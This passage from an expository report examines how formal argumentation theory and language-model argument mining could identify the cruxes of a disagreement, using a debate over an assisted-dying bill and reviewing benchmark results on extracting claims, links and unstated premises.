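V(s + Δ) ≠ V(s), but V(s + Δ′) = V(s) for every Δ′ ⊂ Δ

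Any Δ′ that would make the ranking inconsistent is left out. A crux is a crux set with only one member, and it is a double crux if each person would change their verdict by adopting the other's view.

Crux sets cover people who have several sufficient reasons. Ana has no single crux, but she has a crux set with two members: giving up (c) and reversing her ranking. CFAR's discussions include a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which are enough to support their position. That person has 70 crux sets, because there are 70 ways to choose the four reasons they would have to lose. A tool can accurately report this as "you would have to give up any four of these", which is more useful than naming one of the eight.

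Whether a premise is a crux depends on how it combines with the other premises. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha et al., 2026) uses the standard distinction between *linked* premises, which support a conclusion only jointly, and *convergent* premises, which each support it independently. If a conclusion rests only on two linked premises, both are cruxes, but if it rests on two convergent premises and either would be enough, neither is a crux.

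Deciding what counts as one change can be complicated. Suppose Ben ranks sanctity above protection and protection above autonomy. He can't move autonomy above sanctity and leave everything else alone, because he would then rank autonomy above sanctity, sanctity above protection, and protection above autonomy, which is circular. If he still puts sanctity above protection, autonomy has to go to the top. Then neither (b) nor (d) defeats (a), and he supports the law. By the definition above he has reversed two pairs of values, but to Ben it might feel like a single change of heart. He could also come to support the law by giving up (d) and either accepting (c) or moving autonomy above protection. All three routes involve two changes, and logic alone can't show which one he is most likely to take.

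The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. Twenty possible changes give 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. A computer can check that many for a small debate, but nobody could ask Ben a million hypothetical questions, so a tool would have to calculate which few are worth asking.

### Stability and relevance

Closely related research is about how to choose which questions to ask when some arguments are uncertain. *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Odekerken, 2024) uses frameworks in which some arguments and attacks are certain and others may or may not be present. Deciding whether each uncertain item is present gives a *completion*, which is an ordinary framework. An argument is *stable* if it has the same status in every completion. For an argument that isn't stable, an uncertain item is *relevant* if settling it can help make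 the argument stable.

The Netherlands Police use formal argumentation in a system that takes reports of online trade fraud. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) reports that hundreds of people have used the system every day since September 2019. Suppose someone reports that a parcel never came but doesn't mention whether they paid. The system prompts them for this information because it could change the conclusion. If they didn't pay, no further information could make them a victim of this kind of fraud, so the conclusion is stable and the questioning ends.

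Stability would be just as useful for Ana and Ben. As long as Ben holds (d) and ranks sanctity above autonomy, (a) fails for him whether or not (c) is true. His verdict is stable with respect to the safeguards, so if the aim is to change his mind about the bill, the pair can skip the months of research into review panels.

The definition of relevance is very close to that of a crux. For the grounded rule, Odekerken uses the result that adding an item is relevant to accepting an argument if and only if there is *some* completion in which the argument fails without the item and succeeds with it. But a crux has to make that difference from the person's current position. So if changes can be made one at a time, every member of a crux set is relevant, because it reverses the verdict once the person has made the other changes in the set.

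The converse doesn't hold. Ana, in the first row of the table, rejects (c) and puts autonomy first. Suppose a tool treats both her ranking and her view of the safeguards as open questions, representing the ranking as an uncertain attack from (b) on (a). Then (c) is relevant, because it would decide the matter if she came to put protection first. But it isn't in any of her crux sets, because reversing her ranking is enough to change her verdict, and accepting (c) as well would change it back. Relevance is the better guide when a tool knows little about someone's view, and cruxes are better when it knows a lot.

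*Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends relevance from one argument to several. It studies which uncertainties someone must resolve to settle whether a set of arguments is an acceptable position. This approach would suit disagreements about a package, such as a bill and its safeguards.

Finding relevant items is NP-complete under the grounded rule, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. Odekerken, Borg and Bex show that it is harder still under the preferred rule. This difficulty is unlikely to matter in a debate with a dozen arguments.

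### Degrees of acceptance

In all these frameworks, an argument either defeats another or doesn't. If Ana ranks autonomy first, ten separate arguments about protection don't change her position, because she compares each one with (a) separately. This poorly describes someone who would tolerate one risk but not ten, and it can't represent the many small differences in weight in the previous section. The ranking also can't express "autonomy matters more, unless more than three patients in a thousand die under pressure".

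Graded frameworks give each argument a strength instead. One simple rule is

strength of x = 1 / (1 + the total strength of its attackers)

If we ignore the value rankings, (c) has strength 1 because nothing attacks it. Then (b) has strength 1/2 and (a) has strength 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. Without (c), (b) rises to 1 and (a) falls to 0.5. The difference of 0.17 in (a)'s strength measures how *sensitive* (a) is to (c). If (d) also attacks (a), the strength of (a) is 0.4 with (c) and about 0.33 without it, so its sensitivity to (c) falls to about 0.07.

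A tool could use numbers like these to rank considerations even when no single one is a crux. To determine whether (c) is a crux, it also needs a cut-off for supporting the law. Without (d), (c) is a crux if the cut-off is 0.6, but not if it is 0.45, where (a) passes with or without (c), or 0.7, where (a) fails with or without it. The earlier dispute about double crux involves the same distinction, since people who call anything that shifts their confidence a crux are describing sensitivity, while their critic means only a consideration that changes whether the cut-off is met.

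The strengths in this example come entirely from the pattern of attacks. Nobody asked Ana how strong she finds (b), and a different rule would give different numbers. So I trust the order of the considerations much more than the exact cut-off.

### How the choice of semantics changes the crux

The grounded, preferred and stable rules give the same results for (a), (b) and (c), but a tool's choice of rule may matter when facts are disputed. Bench-Capon proves that, for a given ranking, there is only one preferred position if no circle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Disputed facts create such a circle because they all have the value "fact", so the proof doesn't guarantee a single position in those cases.

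Suppose that Ben puts protection first, has no view about (d), and reads two reports in place of (c):

- (e) Doctors catch nearly all the pressure at the first assessment, so there is little left for the review panel to find.
- (f) Doctors miss most of the pressure, but the panel catches it.

Each report attacks (b), because either way someone catches the pressure. They also attack each other, because they contradict each other about the doctors.

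Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded rule has no starting point, and Ben accepts nothing and doesn't support the law. If he learned that (e) was false, nothing would attack (f), and he would reject (b) and accept (a). He would also reject (b) and accept (a) if he learned that (f) was false, so each report is a crux for him.

The preferred rule gives two positions, {a, e} and {a, f}. Argument (a) is in both, so even a sceptical reasoner accepts it. Ben already supports the law, and he would have to reject both reports to change his position. The question of who catches the pressure is a crux under one rule but not the other, although the arguments are identical.

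Neither rule is obviously right. It seems sensible to accept a conclusion that follows whichever of two contradictory reports is true, but Ben might reasonably wonder whether either report is any good. The police work uses the grounded rule because investigators want a cautious system that gives one answer. A tool for moral disagreements should at least check whether changing the rule changes the crux and, if it does, ask Ben how he treats conflicting evidence.

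### From arguments to premises

Dung's framework does not represent the internal structure of arguments. It shows that (b) attacks (a), but not whether Ben is relying on a claim about how often patients feel like a burden, on an inference from feeling like a burden to being under pressure, or on the unstated premise that no law is acceptable if even one patient dies under pressure. A crux is usually one of these smaller parts of an argument.

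*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, by Modgil and Prakken, describes a general framework for specifying systems that build arguments from premises and two kinds of rules. *Strict* rules guarantee their conclusions, as in a mathematical proof. *Defeasible* rules, such as "if a witness says something, it is usually true", only create a presumption. Arguments are chains of these rules, and the chains determine which arguments attack which. An attack succeeds only if the person doesn't consider the attacked argument stronger, so value rankings can still affect which attacks succeed.

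An opponent can attack an argument in three places. Suppose Ben argues that many dying patients feel like a burden to their families, so they would come under pressure to end their lives. Ana could attack his premise by citing evidence that few patients feel this way. She could attack his conclusion with separate evidence that patients don't come under pressure where a similar law is in force. Or she could attack the inference by arguing that feeling like a burden is the patient's own reason, not pressure from anyone else. Dung's framework represents all three attacks as arrows pointing at (b), but the difference between them matters when looking for cruxes, because the third is partly a dispute about what counts as a free choice.

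Breaking arguments into premises can also reveal cruxes that stay hidden when each argument is treated as a whole. When Ana accepted (c) and put autonomy first, no single change altered her position. But suppose both of her arguments depend on a premise she never mentioned, that doctors can tell a settled wish to die from a passing one. She needs it for (c), because safeguards can't catch pressure if doctors can't recognise it. She also needs it for (a), because the law respects her patients' autonomy only if doctors can tell what those patients really want. If she gave up this premise, she would lose both arguments, so it is a crux for her. Switching (a), (b) and (c) on and off separately would not have found it. In the instructor's Moon example, many reasons similarly depended on one background assumption.

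Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025) show in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* that the opposite mistake is also possible. For example, someone might be choosing between train and bike for a long journey in April. Trains usually run on weekdays. Cycling is fine unless it snows, which it usually doesn't in April. The two arguments are equally strong, so neither wins. News of snow would defeat the argument for cycling, but it could never make the argument for the train succeed, because snow usually stops the trains too. The simpler framework, which treats each argument as a separate item, still marks snow as relevant to the case for the train, because it allows someone to add "it is snowing" without adding what follows from it.

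Odekerken and colleagues conclude that, at least with existing definitions, stability and relevance have to be determined at the level of premises and rules. This is harder to compute, but their program was fast enough on real police data to use in live conversations.

The police system uses rules about fraud that people wrote for it in advance. No such rules exist for Ben's views about dying, so a person or a language model has to extract his premises from what he says and supply the ones he leaves out. The calculated cruxes can only be as good as those premises. Bench-Capon also assumes that both sides agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which others. If Ben thinks (c) is irrelevant because pressure can come from inside a patient's own head, his graph differs from Ana's, and a tool would have to draw both.

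### Do people reason like this?

The definitions describe how someone should reason, given certain arguments. A tool can use them to predict when Ben would change his mind only if they also describe how people actually reason.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested reinstatement, the pattern in which (c) defends (a) against (b). In their first study, 20 people read six sets of everyday arguments. In one set, they read first that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt; then that the battery has just been changed, so it is working; and finally that the garage was closed, so the battery hasn't been changed. After each step, they rated the original conclusion on a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".

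Under all of Dung's rules, the last argument should fully restore the first. In practice, ratings fell after the attack and rose after the defence, but not to their original level.

Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the study with 130 people, 103 of whom completed it (*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*). The average rating was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and the defence (t(102) = 4.636, p < .001). The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

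Graded frameworks seem to predict this. Under the simple rule above, an argument has strength 1 on its own, 0.5 after an attack, and 0.67 once something attacks the attacker. Several researchers, including Polberg and Hunter, have cited the original study in support of graded approaches. Others, including Cramer and Guillaume, have urged caution because there are other explanations. For example, people may play along with an argument until the experimenter raises an objection, and then begin to think of their own. They may reason that if the battery might have been changed, perhaps someone other than the garage changed it.

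Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues ran two more experiments, also with 130 people each, to test this kind of explanation. In one, participants saw all three arguments at once, so no objection came as a surprise. Their ratings were similar to the final ratings in the step-by-step version, which counts against surprise as the explanation. In the other, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car will halt if its battery isn't working. Ratings were higher overall, but the defence still didn't fully restore them. The researchers think the results support at most the principle that an argument without attackers is better than one with them, and they don't consider even that established.

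Rahwan and colleagues also tested the pattern behind reports (e) and (f), where two arguments contradict each other but both defeat the same attacker. The original argument in their example is that Cody can't escape by flying, because Cody doesn't fly. The attack is that Cody is a bird, and the two replies are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. The replies can't both be true, but either would mean that Cody isn't a bird. The preferred rule accepts the original argument here, but the grounded rule doesn't. People's ratings of the original argument recovered about as much as they did with a single reply, so in this respect their reasoning was closer to the preferred rule.

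These experiments were mostly about topics nobody had a stake in, such as batteries and phone bills. Even the one about animal testing, which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues added, asked participants to rate someone else's argument. Ben, by contrast, has spent years worrying about frightened patients. If a tool calculates that (c) would win him over, and he grants (c), he may still be less comfortable with the law than if the question of pressure had never come up. He might also have thought of a new objection in the meantime, in which case the tool should add it to his graph and calculate again.

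## How accurately can AI extract the arguments people state?

Formal argumentation can calculate Ben's cruxes, but only after someone has written down his arguments. Argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims, premises and their links from text, would let a tool start from what he said. Language models can usually find the main point of a short, tidy argument and tell which side a statement is on. They are much worse at identifying which statements in a real conversation support or attack which others. This is a serious weakness here because those links determine whether a premise is a crux.

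### The four steps

Suppose Ben says:

> I've worked on hospice wards. Many dying patients feel like a burden to their families, so they'd come under pressure to end their lives. The bill does have safeguards, but doctors miss this kind of thing.

The first step is to find the argumentative spans, the stretches of text that contribute to the argument. An annotator might mark four: that patients feel like a burden, that they'd come under pressure, that the bill has safeguards, and that doctors miss this kind of thing. The hospice sentence is borderline because it could be either background or a reason to trust what Ben says next.

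The second step is to label each span as a claim or a premise. *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as an assertion of a position that others can support or contest. Labeling can be awkward because the same span can be both a claim and a premise. For example, the remark about feeling like a burden supports the claim "They'd come under pressure", which is also a premise in Ben's case against the bill.

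The third step is to find which spans are linked. Four spans make 12 ordered pairs, only three of which have an obvious link. The student essays researchers often use for testing have about 15 components each, which makes 210 ordered pairs.

The last step is to label each link as support or attack. Feeling like a burden supports the claim about pressure, the safeguards attack that claim, and the remark about doctors attacks the safeguards.

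*Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) reviewed 164 studies and found that some systems take the steps in sequence while others produce the whole structure at once. A sequence lets people check each stage, but mistakes carry into later stages. If the tool misses "the bill does have safeguards", it can't link the remark about doctors to the claim it attacks. As Elguendouze and colleagues point out, many studies avoid this problem by giving the model the correct spans, so their scores are little guide to how a tool would handle raw text.

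### What an F1 score measures

Suppose a tool returns three spans from Ben's speech: the hospice sentence, the part about feeling like a burden and the part about pressure. Two of the three match the annotator's, so its *precision* is 2/3. It found two of the annotator's four, so its *recall* is 2/4. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

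Many benchmarks count a span only if it matches the annotator's exactly. If the tool included the word "so" in the span about pressure and the annotator left it out, only one span would match. Precision would fall to 1/3, recall to 1/4, and F1 to 0.29, half its previous value, even though the tool extracted the same idea.

F1 also weights every component equally. This tool missed both of Ben's statements about safeguards, which might contain the crux, but it would have got the same score if it had found those and missed the other two. A high F1 therefore suggests that a tool has extracted most of an argument correctly, but it doesn't measure how often the tool misses the crux.

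### Finding the components

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) converted 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks with a common form and tested eleven language models on them. Sixteen of the tasks are argument mining. GPT-4.1 did best on these, with an average F1 of 0.536 from instructions alone and 0.597 when the prompt also included four worked examples. Asking it to reason step by step gave 0.542, hardly better than instructions alone.

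These averages mix very different tasks. In some, the model only has to label the relation between two statements as "attack" or "support". In others, it has to divide a whole document into argumentative and non-argumentative spans and is scored on exact matches. On one segmentation task using web discussions about education, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.212 without examples, and Mistral-22b reached 0.270 even after training on that dataset.

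Some of the apparent errors may come from strict scoring rather than a failure to find the arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues tested this with their own pipeline on student essays. When they accepted any span at least 60% similar to the annotator's, F1 was about 0.82. At 80% similarity it was still above 0.60, but when they required identical text it was close to zero. They used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but don't report which model produced which score. The pipeline was evidently finding most of the right passages but cutting them in slightly different places, which would rarely matter for Ana and Ben.

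People don't agree on how to divide up a text either. In *Segmentation of Argumentative Texts by Key Statements for Argument Mining*, Zelch, Hagen and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to mark the key statements in ten texts from online debates. The overlap between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, where 1 would mean identical choices. In one text, the writer said that no major religion supports forced marriage, and then that all of them require some level of consent. The annotators disagreed about which sentence to mark, although either would have captured the point. The researchers also tried PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which did better than older methods but still didn't separate the key statements satisfactorily.

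Models seem to do better when they can put the points in their own words. *ArgCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to summarise each side's points in debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It then used GPT-4o to match the points to individual comments. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 comments. One judged that 82% of the matches were correct and that GPT-4o had made 85% of the matches it should have made. The other put both figures at 92%.

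This is closer to what a crux-finding tool needs than exact spans are. But in a separate check, the same two people found that GPT-4o-mini had missed at least one point in 16% and 17% of the comments, mostly long ones with several points. If Ben talks for ten minutes about frightened patients and says only once that killing is wrong, a tool could easily miss that remark, even though it may be the premise that keeps him opposed to the bill.

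### Finding the links

Pirozelli and colleagues got their best results on 42 short arguments from a textbook on argumentation. Their pipeline identified 92.5% of the main conclusions. It failed when it merged a premise with the conclusion or when the conclusion was unstated. Of the links the researchers checked, 80.57% were correct. Two annotators rated how well the pipeline distinguished linked premises, which work only together, from convergent ones, and gave it an average of 2.85 out of 3.

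But these texts were easy. They averaged 332 characters, about one and a half times the length of Ben's speech, and a textbook author had chosen them to illustrate how arguments work. The researchers also checked links only in arguments where at least two of the pipeline's components matched the textbook's. The figure would probably be lower on raw text.

The same pipeline did far worse on two standard datasets. These are its F1 scores for finding links, on a scale of 0 to 100:

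| Texts | Pipeline finds the components | Researchers supply the correct components |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 20.82 | 51.51 |
| Student essays | 0.41 | 22.88 |

Exact matching explains much of the first column, because a link counts only if the spans at both ends are right. It can't explain the 22.88, where the pipeline already had the correct spans. The essays are much longer than the textbook arguments, so there are more pairs to get wrong.

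Differences between annotation schemes probably lower the score as well. Pirozelli and colleagues note that datasets differ in which kinds of component and link they include. They also differ in whether an argument forms a tree, where each premise leads to only one other statement, or a more general graph, where it can lead to several. Suppose an annotator links "doctors miss this kind of thing" to the safeguards, while a tool links it directly to the claim about pressure. Both are sensible readings of what Ben said, but the scorer counts one missing link and one false one. A system that Morio and colleagues trained on annotated data in 2022 scored 55.72 on the essays, even though it had to find the components itself. Some of its advantage may come from learning the annotators' conventions.

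The set-up also makes a big difference. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) used the same essays and also gave the model the correct components, but considered only pairs of components within the same paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each pair. When it was unsure, two copies of it debated the answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided. F1 for support links was 0.630. This figure and the earlier 22.88 give very different impressions of how well models find links in student essays.

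Essays and abstracts have one author, whereas Ana and Ben answer each other. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, tested three mid-sized open models on the BBC's *Question Time* debates, Reddit comments about the 2016 US presidential debates, and conversations from a cooperative mystery game. They accepted a span if at least half of it overlapped with the annotator's, so small boundary errors don't explain the results. Qwen2.5-14B, with five worked examples, was among the best:

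| Conversations | Precision for links | Recall for links |
|---|---|---|
| *Question Time* | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Reddit | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Mystery game | 0.27 | 0.08 |

On *Question Time*, Qwen recovered fewer than a quarter of the annotators' links, and more than half of the links it reported were wrong. Some of these failures occurred because the extracted spans overlapped too little with the annotators'. The models also proposed few links, mostly between neighbouring statements, whereas about a quarter of the Reddit links joined statements at least three sentences apart. In one thread, somebody replied "You are wrong" to the remark "he's killing it", and a model needs the surrounding conversation to identify what the reply disputes. If Ana answers Ben's worry about pressure five minutes after he raises it, a tool that misses distant links could show the worry as unanswered in its map.

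These are small models, and larger ones may well do better. In *ArgBench*, the larger model in a family scored between 0.037 and 0.102 higher on mining tasks when neither was given examples. A gain of that size would be useful but would still leave most of the links in a conversation missing.

### Telling support from attack

Once a model has the right pair of statements, the last step, recognising whether one supports or attacks the other, is much easier. Bhargava and colleagues found that most of their set-ups were nearly perfect at recognising support and good at recognising attack.

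Attacks are harder to detect partly because they are rare. In Baba and Chudziak's test set, only 42 of 2,407 pairs were attacks, and the Gemini system's F1 for attacks was 0.427. An overall score can hide poor performance on attacks. RoBERTa-base, an older kind of model that Baba and Chudziak trained on the essays, had an F1 of only 0.071 for attacks. It still beat the Gemini system on the average that weights each label by how often it occurs (0.707 to 0.672), because most pairs have no link and it was good at recognising those. The Gemini system scored higher on the average that counts all three labels equally (0.585 to 0.473). A tool for disagreements needs a good score on attacks in particular, since they show where people's arguments conflict.

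Many researchers test AI on the simpler task of judging whether a statement is for or against a position. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski et al., 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.2. For one dataset of sentences about eight controversial topics, including abortion and the death penalty, the model had to answer "for", "against" or "no argument". GPT-5.2 was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On arguments from debate websites, where the only choices were "for" and "against", it was right 91.9% of the time. Asking each question in four different ways and taking a vote raised these figures to 80.4% and 92.4%.

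The most common mistake was to read an argument into a neutral sentence, and the side it was assigned to depended on the topic. Across GPT-5.2 and two strong open models, 43.2% of the errors about the death penalty were neutral sentences read as opposing it. For marijuana, the largest group of errors (33.0%) was neutral sentences read as supporting legalisation. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with a familiar position and default to it. If that happened with assisted dying, a tool could credit one side with arguments nobody had made.

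The models also had trouble with concessions. In a sentence with "but" or "although", they often took the speaker's position from the wrong half. For example, one person declared strong support for the Second Amendment and then said that something had to be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. People who disagree thoughtfully often make concessions like this. If Ana says "I know some patients will feel pressure, but the panel would catch it", a tool might count her remark as an argument for Ben's side.

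### How well people agree

It would be unreasonable to expect a model to match annotators more closely than they match each other. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of sentences and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the same agreement as chance. κ isn't on the same scale as accuracy or F1, so a model with an F1 of 0.7 isn't necessarily as good as annotators with a κ of 0.7.

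For some tasks, models are already about as consistent as people. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) had three open models, including versions of Gemma and Qwen, vote on which sentences of scientific papers contain claims. On 60 sentences, the vote agreed with the majority of human annotators at κ = 0.82, compared with 0.81 between the least consistent annotator and the other two. However, the models tended to find more claims per sentence than people did, and scientific prose is tidier than everyday argument.

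Some apparent model errors are annotator mistakes or close calls. Annotator agreement on the sentences about eight controversial topics was κ = 0.723. Pietroń and colleagues had one new annotator relabel the 442 abortion sentences on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the official label. This annotator considered 205 of them borderline, and sided with the model on 87 of the 442. The other 355 still looked like real errors by the model. Correcting the 87 labels would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on this topic from about 78% to about 82%. The true figure could be lower, because nobody rechecked the sentences on which the model and the original annotators agreed.

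Annotators agree least about whether a tool has left something out, which is the question that matters most for finding cruxes. When Gurjar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o-mini had missed any points, their two annotators agreed at only κ = 0.33. An annotator has to guess what a stranger on Reddit meant to say, but a tool that is talking to Ben can show him its list of his points and ask what is missing. It probably should, because a benchmark can't show whether that list is complete.

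### New topics and new kinds of text

Developers who want to analyse conversations about assisted dying will rarely have annotated examples of them, so they must rely on models trained on other texts. Ajjour and colleagues tested how well accuracy carries over by training eight open models on every task in *ArgBench* except the one used for testing. On web discussions about education, every model found argumentative spans less accurately than when it had been trained on those discussions, with F1 falling by 0.003 to 0.123. Mistral-22b, for example, dropped from 0.270 to 0.167. Other skills transferred better. Mistral-22b's score for spotting personal attacks on an opponent fell only from 0.912 to 0.890.

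Worked examples from one kind of conversation don't fully carry over to another either. Bhargava and colleagues took the examples in their prompts from *Question Time*, and their models found the fewest links in the mystery game, which differs most from a political debate. The game's players cooperated to solve a puzzle in longer conversations, with their arguments more spread out. A careful conversation between Ana and Ben might resemble the game in some ways and the debate in others.

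It's also hard to know how the latest models would score, because researchers often choose older ones on purpose. In September 2026, Elguendouze and colleagues left out GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-2-XL, OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B, because they wanted to separate the benefit of their method from that of a stronger model. Newer models will probably be better at following a long conversation. But being more capable won't help a model predict whether a particular group of annotators would have included the word "so", so exact-match scores may improve less than the maps themselves. A developer would learn more by annotating a few dozen conversations of the kind the tool will handle and checking whether it finds the important points and the links between them.

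### Values and value tensions

Even a perfect map of what Ana and Ben said might not include the values behind it. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, Singh (2026) tested whether models can extract values, points of agreement, and value tensions from a discussion. A value tension is a conflict between two legitimate values, such as autonomy and protection, and is the closest of the three to a crux.

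Singh wrote six artificial transcripts about public safety and used them to test Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with three kinds of prompt. The best combination, Gemma 2 with instructions and no examples, had an F1 of 0.576 for all three things together. Singh also scored two people's separate annotations of the transcripts against each other, which gave an F1 of only 0.50.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that Gemma did better than people. Singh scored Gemma against the labels the annotators agreed on after discussing their differences. The thesis gives enough detail to score the annotators in the same way, if we assume they added nothing new during the discussion. One annotator scores about 0.94 and the other about 0.57, so Gemma did roughly as well as the weaker annotator and far worse than the stronger one.

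The thesis reports separate scores for value tensions only for an earlier stage, when Singh refined the prompts using Llama 3.1 8B and five House of Commons debates. In the last round, F1 was 0.460 for values, 0.351 for points of agreement and 0.167 for value tensions. Most of the values Llama identified were correct (precision 0.906), but it found only 31% of those the annotators had listed. Most of the tensions it identified were wrong. It kept reporting a tension when one speaker was weighing two options. If Ana feels torn between choice and safety, for example, that doesn't show that she and Ben disagree about them.

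Singh also asked another model, DeepSeek R1 14B, to grade the results. Its ranking of the combinations was almost unrelated to their ranking by F1. It gave every combination more than 4.5 out of 5 overall, so a developer who relied on grades like these would conclude that the problem was solved.

Larger models do much better on an easier version of the task. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment or stability, in everyday dilemmas people posted online. Two annotators both accepted 92% of the 800 values it named. But each post set out two clear options, and the annotators were checking GPT-4o's answers, which is easier than coming up with the same answers independently.

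*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to detect which values a text involves, then GPT-4.1 to decide whether the text endorses, discourages or only discusses each one. The Reddit study of value profiles lacked this second step. The models' labels agreed with those of human annotators at about κ = 0.62 on 240 examples. Two people agreed with each other at 0.75 on the first step alone, deciding whether a value was present.

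To report a value tension between Ana and Ben, a tool has to do more than either of these systems. It has to attribute autonomy to Ana and protection to Ben, and then recognise that they are applying those values to the same decision. Ana and Ben could talk at length about choice and safety but rank them identically and disagree only about how reliable the safeguards are.

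## Can AI supply the premises people leave unstated?

A tool may find every claim Ben made and link them correctly but still miss the crux, because the crux could be something he took for granted. Language models are good at writing a premise that completes an argument, but many premises can complete the same argument. Recent studies mostly test whether an added premise fits the text, which doesn't show that the speaker believes it.

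### Why the value premise goes missing

People leave out premises they expect their audience to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Humane Society coordinator who wanted a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that minor penalties would not deter people enough. The argument needs two more premises: that prison would deter better, and that penalties should deter. Someone who thinks punishment should depend only on what the offender deserves could accept every factual claim in the argument and still reject it.

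Value premises are also easy to skip because they tend to be general, while people argue about particular cases. *Arguments IV*, an Indiana University textbook chapter on hidden premises, gives the example of Avery, who wants a killer jailed for life. This reasoning would make sense if Avery believed that anyone who kills should go to jail for life. The chapter warns that attributing this belief to Avery is speculative, since Avery may believe something else or just be having a knee-jerk reaction.

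Leaving a premise unstated can protect it from criticism. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes research on Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied, but voters objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims openly.

The missing premise isn't always about values, though. Pastor and Oostdijk had annotators reconstruct what was left unstated in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. A keyword search found verdicts such as "is good" or "is desirable" in 12.1% of the reconstructions about immigration but only 0.4% of those about COVID-19. The search misses values expressed in other words, but some of the missing premises were plainly factual. One person didn't want the vaccine because they hoped to have babies, which makes sense only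 if they thought vaccines cause infertility.

### One argument, three cruxes

Suppose Ben says only "patients would be pressured, so do not legalise it". He might be relying on the absolute or the balancing premise from earlier, or on a third one about exposure to pressure:

| Unstated premise | What could change Ben's mind |
|---|---|
| **Absolute:** no law is acceptable if even one patient dies under pressure because of it | Proof that safeguards catch every case |
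| **Balancing:** no law is acceptable if it does more harm through pressure than good through choice | Evidence that safeguards miss few cases, or giving more weight to choice |
| **Exposure:** no law is acceptable if it puts dying people under pressure to end their lives, even if none of them gives in | Evidence that patients wouldn't feel pressure in the first place |

Ben could also change his mind by giving up the premise itself. The absolute premise needs the further factual claim that the safeguards would miss somebody, and the balancing premise needs the claim that the harm would be greater than the good. The exposure premise needs no further claim. It makes argument (c), that safeguards reliably catch pressure, irrelevant, because the patient has already felt the pressure by the time a review panel catches it.

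A tool that picked one of these premises would therefore also be picking Ben's crux. Nothing in his sentence shows which one is right.

### Ways of filling the gap

One approach is to add premises until the argument is *deductively valid*, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This helps with finding cruxes because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one of its premises.

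But validity is too easy to achieve. If P stands for all the stated premises and C for the conclusion, adding "if P, then C" makes any argument valid. Logicians call this the *associated conditional*. In Ben's argument, it is "if patients would be pressured, Parliament should not legalise assisted dying". We already knew that Ana rejects this.

More general premises are more informative but harder to attribute to the speaker. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier discusses Garrett Hardin's argument that nobody would be shocked by sterilising a woman after her twentieth child, so society could lower the number until it controlled population growth. Adding the associated conditional (if his premise is true, so is his conclusion) just repeats his reasoning. One could instead add the more general premise that any operation permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme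 but socially significant one. Critics could easily attack that premise, but Hardin may never have believed it.

Govier also questions the assumption that a sincere speaker must hold beliefs that guarantee the conclusion. People often believe things that their reasons support but don't guarantee. Ben may think that pressure on patients is a strong reason against the bill without accepting any rule that makes it decisive. In that case, every valid reconstruction would attribute to him a more rigid view than he holds.

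Another approach uses *argumentation schemes*, which are patterns of everyday reasoning such as arguing from expert opinion or from bad consequences. The philosopher Douglas Walton and two colleagues catalogued 60 of them. An analyst decides which pattern the speaker is using and fills in its missing parts. Ben seems to be arguing from bad consequences, so the analyst should look for a premise about why pressure is bad enough to rule out the law.

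A scheme rules out premises unrelated to the speaker's kind of reasoning, but all three of Ben's candidates could still fit. People can also disagree about which scheme an argument uses. Pastor and Oostdijk's corpus paper classifies the argument about vaccines and babies as an "argument from sign". Their later paper, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), classifies it as an argument from negative consequences. Both papers add the same premise about infertility, so the choice of scheme made no difference here, but it could in a harder case.

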